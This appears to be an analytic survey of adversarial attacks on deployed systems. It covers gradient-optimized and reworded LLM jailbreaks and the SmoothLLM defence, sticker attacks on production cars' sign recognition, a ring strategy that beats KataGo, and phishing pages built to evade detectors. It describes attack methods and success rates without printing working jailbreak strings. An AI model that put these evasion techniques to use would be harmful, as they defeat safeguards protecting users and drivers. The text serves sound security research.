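A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model give a reply that its developer trained it not to give. Some jailbreaks consist of a harmful request and a string of apparent nonsense, whose tokens an optimizer chose using a model's gradients. A user is extremely unlikely to type such a string by accident. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of 20 tokens, so even if a trillion trillion of them worked, a string chosen at random would have about a 1 in 10⁷⁰ chance of working.

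These strings can also be very fragile. *SmoothLLM* (2023) found that inserting random characters amounting to 10% of the string, or replacing a continuous stretch of that length, cut the attack's success rate to below 1%. The defence built on this resembles randomized smoothing. It randomly edits several copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the jailbreak worked. An attack that survives each edit with probability 1% wins a vote among 11 copies less than once in a billion tries, but one that survives with probability 60% wins 75% of the time.

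The mathematical guarantee for SmoothLLM assumed that a jailbreak string stops working whenever at least k of its characters are changed. Taken literally, this means that no very different string could also work. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaced the assumption with a probability that the attack still works. Later evaluations let attackers adapt to defences of this general kind, and often found the defences much weaker than the original tests had suggested.

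A failure that persists when someone rewords the question is a different kind of risk, because ordinary users can reach it without copying an exact string. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful questions. The chance of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude with the wording. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply rose from about one in a million to 19% with the rewording most likely to produce one. An attacker who found that rewording would need about five tries on average to get a harmful reply.

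These results show that elicitation probability is sensitive to wording, but not how much of the failure persists across all the rewordings of a question. The table of examples gives only the worst of the 25 versions. A developer who tests a single wording could find the model almost perfectly safe and miss a failure that is common under a different wording.

### When the calculation doesn't apply

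Real queries aren't independent, because users retry failed requests, continue long conversations and ask about the same news. The expected number of failures stays the same, but the failures arrive in groups. If the 100 failures expected in a billion queries came in independent groups of 100, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none. Test prompts can also be related. Zhao warns that 2,000 related observations may contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones, so 10,000 variations on 100 questions are much weaker evidence than the formula assumes.

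An average can also hide a much higher risk for a small group. If all the failures fall on the 0.1% of queries that come from one group of users, an overall failure rate of one in ten million means a rate of one in 10,000 for that group.

An attacker's prompts come from a different distribution than ordinary users' prompts. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment prompts from the same source and didn't study attackers who adapt their prompts to the model. If 1% of an attacker's prompts succeed, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure, even if ordinary users see one failure in ten million queries. An optimized string may have practically no chance of appearing in normal use and still work almost every time the attacker submits it. Once the attacker publishes it, other people can copy it, and the failure rate measured on earlier users' prompts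 no longer applies.

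## Tests on commercial and complete systems

Anyone with a printer can copy a published road-sign attack. Laboratory results don't establish whether the copy will work on a production car, because an attacker usually can't examine the manufacturer's model, and the car's software combines the model's output from many frames before displaying a sign or braking.

### Four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the first large-scale test of published sign attacks on commercial cars, described in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* and presented at a security conference in February 2025. They tested four borrowed or rented cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, they call the cars C1 to C4 and list five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson), one of which they did not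 test.

The researchers tested hiding attacks, which use stickers to stop a system from detecting a sign. They chose three methods that had already transferred between models in physical tests: RP2 (the detector version of Eykholt and colleagues' stickers), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). None of the inventors had released their code, so the researchers rebuilt the attacks. They generated each attack using two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, without querying the cars.

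They then drove each car past each printed sign three times, at 5 mph in bright sun on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, which is before the car passes a stop sign and just after it passes a speed limit sign.

| Car and function | Attack versions tested | Versions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | 6 | 0 |
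| C2, stop sign | 6 | 2 |
| C2, 25 mph limit | 6 | 0 |
| C3, 25 mph limit | 6 | 0 |
| C4, 25 mph limit | 6 | 0 |

The two successful versions, RP2 made on Faster R-CNN and SIB made on YOLO v5, worked in all three runs. With the detectors swapped, neither attack worked on C2 at all. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests.

The earlier transfer rates poorly predicted which attack would work. RP2 had transferred 18.9% of the time between research models, yet one version of it reliably fooled C2. FTE had transferred 89.8% of the time but failed on all four cars tested here, although its inventors had reported success on one unnamed car.

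Three runs are a small sample. An attack that works 63% of the time would still fail in all three in about one test out of 20. Wang, Xie and colleagues reply that each run gives the system many chances to detect the sign, and that all three runs had the same outcome. That is a fair point about the conditions on that sunny afternoon, but repeating a run in the same light gives little information about other conditions.

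They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This figure counts every car sold by all five brands, including the one they didn't test, so it is probably too high.

### Signs that stay in memory

While investigating the failures, the researchers found that some cars store a detected sign until they have passed it. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the sign's location. C2, C3 and C4 still treated the sign as present every time, while C1 never did. Object tracking typically keeps an object for at most about three seconds after the last detection. The researchers call the longer storage spatial memorization.

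This makes hiding a sign much harder and inventing one much easier. Suppose the camera records 30 frames as the car approaches, the frames are independent, and a single detection is enough to store a sign. If an attack hides a real sign in 90% of frames, the chance that it hides the sign in all 30 is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%

If another attack makes the system detect a false sign in only 10% of frames, the chance that it succeeds at least once is

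1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

A majority vote, as in Graese and colleagues' calculation, would reverse both results. The hiding attack would almost always work, and the false sign almost never would. If the frames were perfectly correlated, memory would make no difference, and the success rates would be 90% for the hiding attack and 10% for the false sign.

To hide a sign from a car with this kind of memory, the attacker needs a misclassified region that contains every image the camera records on the approach, whereas a false sign only has to touch the error set briefly. (Gilmer and colleagues' vandal, who knocks the sign over, leaves nothing to detect in any frame.)

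Wang, Xie and colleagues turned this into two measures of success. They divide the distance over which the system can detect a sign into n equal bands and measure fᵢ, the share of frames in band i in which the attack works. If the detection distance is d, the car's speed is v and the system needs time t to store a sign, the car has m = d/(v·t) chances to store it. Then

hiding success = f₁^(m/n) × f₂^(m/n) × … × fₙ^(m/n)

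false-sign success = 1 − (1 − f₁)^(m/n) × … × (1 − fₙ)^(m/n)

With five chances and a 50% success rate in every band, hiding succeeds 3.1% of the time and a false sign succeeds 96.9% of the time. The researchers highlight this gap of 93.8 percentage points. It was calculated, not measured on cars, and is the largest gap the formulas allow for five chances if the success rate is the same in every band.

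The gaps were smaller but still substantial when calculated from success rates measured on printed signs. With full knowledge of the detector, SIB scored 45.1% for hiding a stop sign and 87.6% for creating a false one. On six other detectors, its scores averaged 12.4% and 64.2%. By the usual measure, the average share of frames in which an attack works, SIB's hiding attack had ranked above its false-sign attack.

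The table shows the hiding attacks when the attacker knows the detector.

| Attack | Average share of frames hidden | Share hidden in the worst distance band | Hiding success with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

The formulas multiply the bands as if they were independent, which they probably aren't. But if one detected frame is enough to store the sign, the chance of hiding it all the way can't exceed the share hidden in the worst band, however strongly the frames are related. RP2 therefore couldn't do better than 10%. (FTE's score is slightly above its worst band because the measure averages neighbouring bands when a sign takes longer to store.)

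Memory doesn't fully explain why attacks failed on the real cars. C1 doesn't store stop signs, yet all six attacks on it failed. C2 does store them, and it was the only car that any attack fooled. A simpler explanation, at least for C1, is that the attacks didn't transfer to the manufacturer's model.

The slow driving may also have made hiding signs harder than it would be on a road. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but about three at 35 mph. If the system takes one second to store a sign and an attack blocks each attempt 90% of the time, the researchers' formula gives an overall success rate for the attack of about 9% at 5 mph and 71% at 35 mph.

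They didn't test false signs on the cars, although by their own analysis these are the greater danger. They note that an earlier study tried one on a single Tesla model. They recorded only what the dashboard displayed, so the failure on C2 is a fault in a real product but doesn't show that a car would drive through a junction.

### From a missed sign to a missed stop

An earlier study from the same laboratory did measure whether the car stops, but in simulation. For *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed full-size stop signs carrying published attack patterns and filmed them from the road at distances of 4 to 45 metres. They measured how often four detectors found the sign in each of nine distance bands. A simulated car then drove towards a stop sign while software deleted detections of the sign to match the measured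 rates. The car also ran an object tracker, a lane-following planner from Baidu's Apollo system and a speed controller from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance product.

The car stopped without a violation in every test at 25, 30 and 35 mph, under all five combinations of attack and detector, although the most successful combination, RP2 on YOLO v2, had a success rate of 71.2% against the detector alone.

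The 71.2% average is misleading because it covers all nine distance bands, and in the five beyond 20 metres YOLO v2 also failed to detect the unaltered sign. In the four nearer bands, it missed the altered sign in 35% of frames on average and the unaltered sign in 24%.

SIB on YOLO v3 failed for a different reason. At 30 mph the simulated car needs about 15 metres to stop, and between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames. The tracker discards a sign only after several misses in a row. The researchers tried several limits, including six. If frames are independent, the chance of missing the sign in any given six frames is less than one in a million. Real misses tend to come in runs, so the simulation may have made the tracker look somewhat more reliable than it is.

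#### Two faults in the attacks

Wang, Luo and colleagues traced the failures to two design choices, both about the sizes simulated when creating the attacks. The attacks use Athalye and colleagues' method of averaging over many simulated views.

The published attacks gave every sign size, measured in pixels, the same weight. But a sign's size in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so at a constant speed the sign looks small for most of a car's approach. The number of frames at size s is proportional to 1/s². If a sign grows from 30 to 240 pixels, 57% of the frames show it at between 30 and 60 pixels, but an attack that weights all sizes equally gives that range only 14% of the total weight.

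The attacks also covered an arbitrary range of distances. Hiding the sign doesn't help the attacker once the car is too close to stop, or at distances where the detector can't find the sign anyway. A wide range makes the optimization harder. In a simulated test of RP2, optimizing the attack on signs of 30 to 100 pixels gave an average success rate of 70.5%, compared with 51.9% for 30 to 416 pixels.

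The researchers corrected both faults and repeated the test, with ten runs for each case. They left out speeds at which the car also ran unaltered stop signs.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Violations, published attack | Violations, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
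| FTE, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The average violation rate rose from zero to about 70%. Correcting only the weighting of sizes raised it by about 20 percentage points, and correcting only the range raised it by about 28. The 10% result for FTE needed an additional adjustment.

The published attacks did cause failures in some systems. At 35 mph, FTE on YOLO v5 caused violations in 20% or 50% of runs, depending on the tracker's settings, when the car braked gently at 3.4 m/s². It caused none under the same settings when the car braked hard at 6 m/s². Gentle braking from 35 mph takes about 36 metres, compared with 20 for hard braking, so the car has to detect the sign at a distance where the attack hid it in almost every frame. A published T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians led to an average collision rate of 47%, which the redesign raised to 82%.

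These simulated cars had ordinary trackers, which drop a sign after enough misses. Storing detected signs, as C2, C3 and C4 do, would help by an amount that depends on speed. Suppose one detected frame is enough to store the sign, the camera records 20 independent frames a second, and the car brakes hard. At the measured rates, the redesigned FTE attack on YOLO v5 would succeed about 63% of the time at 35 mph, meaning that the sign would stay undetected until it was too late to stop. At 30 mph, the car can start braking as late as 15 metres from the sign, so the attack would succeed only about 0.2% of the time.

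The redesigned attacks were designed with full knowledge of the detector, which nobody had for the four production cars, so their success doesn't contradict the failure of attacks on those cars.

### Losing positions that a Go program misjudges

Attackers have done much better against complete Go programs, which they could study for as long as they liked. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program. As with spam, there is no original input to measure a distance from. The attacker can make only legal moves and must reach a position that KataGo misjudges, while KataGo chooses every other move.

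The researchers trained a second program to do this. It played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply, but had no access to the network's weights. It first won by making KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked that with a simple rule about passing and trained the program again.

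The new attacker got KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

Go programs look ahead before each move, and researchers measure this search in visits. At 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than any human, yet the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. The attacker also won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, a search that takes over an hour per move on a fast home computer. In five games that KataGo lost, the researchers gave it a billion visits at its last chance to win, and it still chose a losing move each time.

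The attacker wasn't good at Go. Amateurs beat it easily, and on a public server it ranked among novices.

#### How a person did it

Kellin Pelrine, a coauthor and Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and then used it without a computer's help. He would:

1. Build a small group of stones and let the program surround it, which creates the ring.
2. Surround the ring in turn, while holding enough of the board elsewhere for the capture to decide the game.
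3. Make the capture unavoidable before the program's search discovers the danger.

On the KGS Go server, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available, which other people had set up. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. The strategy also worked on Leela Zero, a separately developed program, and other players have used it against several others.

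The trained attacker did less well than Pelrine against programs other than KataGo. Without further training, it won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It chose its moves by predicting KataGo's replies, while Pelrine could adapt the general idea to a new opponent.

These positions seem to be extremely rare in ordinary play. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. But a person can reach the misjudged positions by many different sequences of moves, so they aren't isolated. The error appears to depend on the ring itself. On a small board, a later program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9% in a position that was won for Black. When researchers changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right.

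#### What later defences achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo at only 32 visits. Wang, Gleave and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

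In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested KataGo after more of this training, along with two other defences. One was nine rounds of training that alternated between an attacker and the defended program. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer trained from scratch.

| Defence | Search by the defended program | Games won by a new attacker |
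|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 visits | 78% |

All four attackers in the table used rings. The variations look much alike to a human player, and someone who can beat one can almost certainly beat them all, but the programs didn't generalize in that way. Another attacker found a different fault in the December 2023 version. It induced KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit and won 91% of games at 512 visits, though more search largely stopped that attack.

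The defences did make attacks harder. Against the program that had been through nine rounds, an attacker trained without access to the intermediate versions won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy one of the new ring attacks against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. But he copied another on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits, and he found the vision transformer the easiest to beat with a ring attack.

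A test on a complete system gives direct evidence only about the version tested and the attacks tried on it. Between 2022 and 2023, the same Go attack went from winning nearly every game to winning none, and training the attack further then restored much of its success. A software update could likewise repair C2's stop-sign recognition or create a similar fault in C1. The sign attacks tested on those cars date from 2018 to 2022, so the results don't cover newer patches such as those Yan and colleagues reported in 2026.

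Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack took little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the defended program took 282 GPU-days and training its attackers took 5,114. The defender had to do both, because each round of defence needed a new attack to learn from. The researchers suggest that faster ways of finding attacks might eventually let a defender train against enough of them to close the gap.

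## Practitioner surveys and recorded attacks

Researchers attacked the cars and Go programs to find out how those systems fail, whereas criminals attack models for money or access and rarely explain their methods. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simple tactics, and that companies have therefore given little priority to defences against adversarial examples. Much of their evidence comes from a phishing detector.

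### Phishing pages close to the boundary

A phishing page imitates a well-known company's website to steal passwords or card details. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect such pages. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand.

Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe how a deployed detector of this kind works:

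1. The detector compares a page's appearance with the genuine pages of every brand it tracks. If the page is one of these, the detector accepts it.
2. Otherwise, it takes the highest similarity score. A high score means that the page is probably imitating that brand, so the detector blocks it.
3. A low score means that the page probably belongs to some unrelated site, so the detector accepts it.
4. If the score is in between, users can still open the page, but it joins a queue for a person to check.

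Suppose the two thresholds are 0.9 and 0.5. A close copy of a bank's login page scores 0.95, and the detector blocks it. If the logo is blurred, the copy scores 0.8 and goes into the queue. If the logo is missing, the copy scores 0.4 and the detector passes it as harmless.

The vast majority of the 9,000 pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Two researchers examined 100 of the remaining pages and tried to infer how each had evaded the detector. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reprints the counts. The most common tactics were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). Other pages left out the name (16) or the logo (13), used a different logo (12) or stretched it (11). The counts for all eleven tactics total 147, so some pages used more than one.

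These changes are visible, and making them takes no knowledge of the model. The detector's score falls as a page looks less like the brand, so a phisher can guess which changes will help. Nobody can guess in the same way which tiny pixel changes will fool a photo classifier. Like spammers, phishers depend on the volume of the error set among the pages they can easily produce. (The count of 9,000 doesn't give that volume, which also depends on how many phishing pages the detector examined.)

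Some of the 100 pages may not be adversarial examples, because a blurred logo could result from careless copying. Apruzzese and colleagues note that someone would have to ask the attacker to be certain of the intention. They attribute most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted.

The sample also leaves out the most successful evasions, because a page that scores below the lower threshold never enters the queue. An attacker who optimized a page would want such a score. Warren He and colleagues similarly aimed well past the boundary in their attack on the voting defence. Although the 100 pages are good evidence that crude evasion is common, they are therefore weak evidence that optimized evasion is absent.

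### The victim has to believe the page too

A phishing page that gets past the detector still has to fool a person. Yuan and colleagues showed 470 people a mixture of legitimate and phishing pages. Half saw ordinary phishing pages, and the other half saw pages that had evaded a detector, including some of the 100 from real attacks. Participants spotted the evasive pages from real attacks more easily than ordinary phishing pages, so the crude tactics that help a page evade the detector also make it less likely to fool people.

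The researchers' own changes were often less noticeable. Three of the four kinds they tried fooled people about as well as ordinary phishing did, and only added typos stood out. When the researchers put small images at the bottom of a page, participants recognised it as phishing 58% of the time if the page was short and the images were visible at once, but only 27% of the time if the page was too long to fit on the screen. Only two brands had long pages, so the difference may partly reflect those brands.

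Participants in one study knew that it was about phishing, which probably made them more alert than usual. Draganovic and colleagues didn't tell their 126 participants that the study was about phishing, and found that some well-made evasive pages fooled almost everyone, while most people easily recognised others.

### Why guessing can be enough

Phishers can publish many pages, so they don't need any particular one to succeed. If a detector blocks 95% of phishing pages, 50 out of 1,000 get through even when the phisher makes no effort to evade it. A simple trick that lowers the detection rate to 90% doubles that to 100. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) found that easy, realistic changes reduced the performance of several research detectors by 3% to 10%, though the most realistic changes did not affect some detectors.

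Optimizing against a complete system can be much harder than optimizing against a model alone. According to *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Facebook's spam filter has four layers, and the first ones block large-scale activity such as repeated queries. Deep learning is used mostly in the last layer, which few events reach. The filter's response combines several layers and is delayed, so a spammer may not learn which message triggered it, or even that a model was involved, and a label-only search depends on that feedback.

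Experienced people can also evade detectors without an optimizer. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit and the winning team was the last. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that counting queries leaves out the time people spend, which may matter more to a criminal.

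### Surveys of companies

Microsoft researchers Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organizations. They asked which attack on machine learning would affect each organization most. Ten chose poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and six chose theft of the model. Only two chose adversarial examples, and none chose physical ones such as altered road signs. (The answers add up to 29, although each organization could choose only one.)

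One security analyst said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic" compared with targeted phishing and malware. But only five of the organizations had a working knowledge of such attacks, and their security engineers mostly couldn't detect them. Few of the organizations had cars, drones or other physical products, so the respondents' low ranking of physical attacks is weak evidence about those industries.

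Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but most of them described a different problem, such as a data breach, or gave too little detail to classify. Of the three who described evasion, two reported image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles and doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. The third reported that people had spammed a recruitment system to improve their job search.

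One participant described users who tried different comments to see which ones triggered a spam filter, then shared what they learned. This is a manual search for misclassified inputs, divided among many people.

Participants who considered evasion irrelevant to their company most often said that an attacker couldn't reach the necessary data. Others said that evasion didn't apply to their product or that nobody would have a motive.

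Concern about attacks is a poor measure of how often they happen. Survey participants who already knew about adversarial machine learning were more concerned about it, but those who had experienced a circumvention were not significantly more concerned about any particular attack.

#### Do outsiders have the access that attacks require?

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 about what outsiders can see and submit. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both obtain the model and submit inputs to it, the access needed for a white-box attack. Another 34.6% allowed outsiders to submit inputs but not to access the model.

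The survey also compared the number of queries that outsiders can make with the number needed in 11 papers on black-box attacks.

| Number of queries | Practitioners who allow this many | Attack papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 0 |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
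| No answer | 19.1% | – |

An attack that needs 1,000 queries is possible on about 24% of these systems. Reducing the number of queries to 100 raises that only to about 29%, because most systems that allow any queries allow either fewer than 100 or an unlimited number. Another 7.4% of practitioners let outsiders submit inputs but not see the results, so an attacker would have to rely on adversarial examples transferring from another model.

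White-box access is therefore rare, but many systems are open to a patient black-box attacker. These figures measure only the opportunity to attack, and a company that allows unlimited queries may have nothing a criminal wants.

#### A small survey from 2026

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), the more recent survey, had only 12 professional participants, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. It found that concern about attacks was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. Only one of its six statistical tests would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple testing. The survey adds almost no evidence about how often attacks occur.

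### Recorded cases

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. They found no incident that was caused by adversarial examples or involved an attacker computing gradients. The search is now more than three years old, and the database can't include attacks that nobody disclosed.

Siva Kumar and colleagues called for a shared catalogue of attacks on machine learning, like the one that the non-profit organization MITRE maintains for conventional hacking. MITRE's ATLAS now serves that purpose, and labels each case study as an incident or an exercise. The taxonomy published by NIST, the American standards agency, classifies attacks by features such as the attacker's goal and knowledge. It helps people describe attacks consistently, but a method's inclusion isn't evidence that criminals use it.

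Criminals have evaded complete security systems. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied phishing messages that had passed every layer of protection at five companies over ten months. The researchers had to build a tool to get past cloaking, which hides a phishing page from automated scanners. With cloaking, the scanner's model may correctly classify a harmless page while the victim sees a different one, so the attacker doesn't need a misclassified region. Employees had reported all the messages, so the collection leaves out any that fooled both the filters and the recipients.

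Researchers, by contrast, have often used optimized inputs against commercial products. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack that uses gradients to choose which parts of a file to change. In response to the objection that real attackers don't compute gradients, it also considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best.

| Case | Who did it | Method |
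|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages, July 2022 | Criminals | Crude visible changes, perhaps not all deliberate |
| Phishing emails at five companies | Criminals | Evasion of the whole system, including cloaking |
| Comments that tested a spam filter | Ordinary users | Trial and error |
| Phishing contest, 2021 | Contestants | Expert knowledge in two of the top three teams |
| Production malware detector, 2025 | Researchers | Optimization with gradients |
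| Four production cars | Researchers | Optimization on other models |

The claim that criminals do not use optimized attacks rests on fewer independent sources than it seems to. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues for its statement that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection. Apruzzese also coauthored both studies of how people respond to evasive phishing pages.

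### What the lack of recorded attacks can prove

An optimized attack enters the public record only if someone notices it, works out how it was done and publishes the result. If r is the share of attacks that pass all three steps, then

expected recorded attacks = actual attacks × r

With no recorded attacks, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/r on the actual number, where r is the probability that an attack is recorded. If companies notice half of the attacks, trace one in 50 of those to an optimized input and publish one in 20 of the traced ones, r is one in 2,000 and the bound is about 6,000 attacks. If companies traced and published every attack they noticed, the bound would be about six.

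Tracing an incident to an adversarial example is probably the weakest step in recording these attacks. A bank will usually notice stolen money, and a user may report a phishing page, but neither needs to find out why a model accepted the input. Apruzzese and colleagues call for research into the forensics of adversarial examples, and say that real attackers may compute gradients, although "we cannot prove it (yet)".

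Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners anonymously, and none described a criminal attack that used gradients, so corporate secrecy can't fully explain the lack of cases. The sample wasn't random, and only 28.7% of participants claimed any knowledge of adversarial machine learning. If the sample had been random and every participant had recognised such attacks, the result would put the share of practitioners who had encountered one below about 2%.

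Years of deployment also provide some evidence, particularly for spam and phishing filters. Attackers earn money by evading these filters and try to do so every day, so if optimization gave them a large advantage, some would probably have adopted it and left traces. The lack of recorded attacks on road signs is much weaker evidence about whether such attacks would work, since few people have a financial reason to alter a sign.

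The record may also be empty because simpler methods cost less, in which case it reflects attackers' current preferences rather than the strength of the models. According to a comment quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues, the main expense is building a tool that can produce varied attacks without obvious common features, not the optimization itself. Criminals might change their methods if such a tool became cheaper to build, or if detectors stopped missing pages with blurred logos, even if the models' misclassified regions stayed the same.

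### Data that could settle the question

Companies could learn more by auditing a random sample of the inputs their models confidently accepted. A queue of uncertain cases underrepresents attackers who aim for inputs the model misclassifies with high confidence. If experts found 3,000 malicious inputs among the accepted ones and none showed signs of optimization, the optimized share would probably be below 0.1%. Companies would also need to report how many malicious inputs they received and blocked, so others could calculate a success rate.

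To tell whether an attacker used optimization, investigators could compare each malicious input with random edits of the same kind and size. If many randomly edited pages also evade the detector, the attacker probably didn't need an optimizer. If none of 1,000 does, the attacker must have chosen the change carefully or been very lucky. Stored queries could then help show whether the attacker searched against the company's own system or transferred the attack from another model.

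The audits would be most informative if companies repeated them after fixing the weaknesses that crude attacks exploit. A rise in optimized inputs would support the view that attackers had been using easier methods instead. If optimized inputs stayed rare while criminals kept trying to get through, easier inputs that the model misclassifies could no longer explain the rarity, although attackers might still be bypassing the model with methods such as cloaking.
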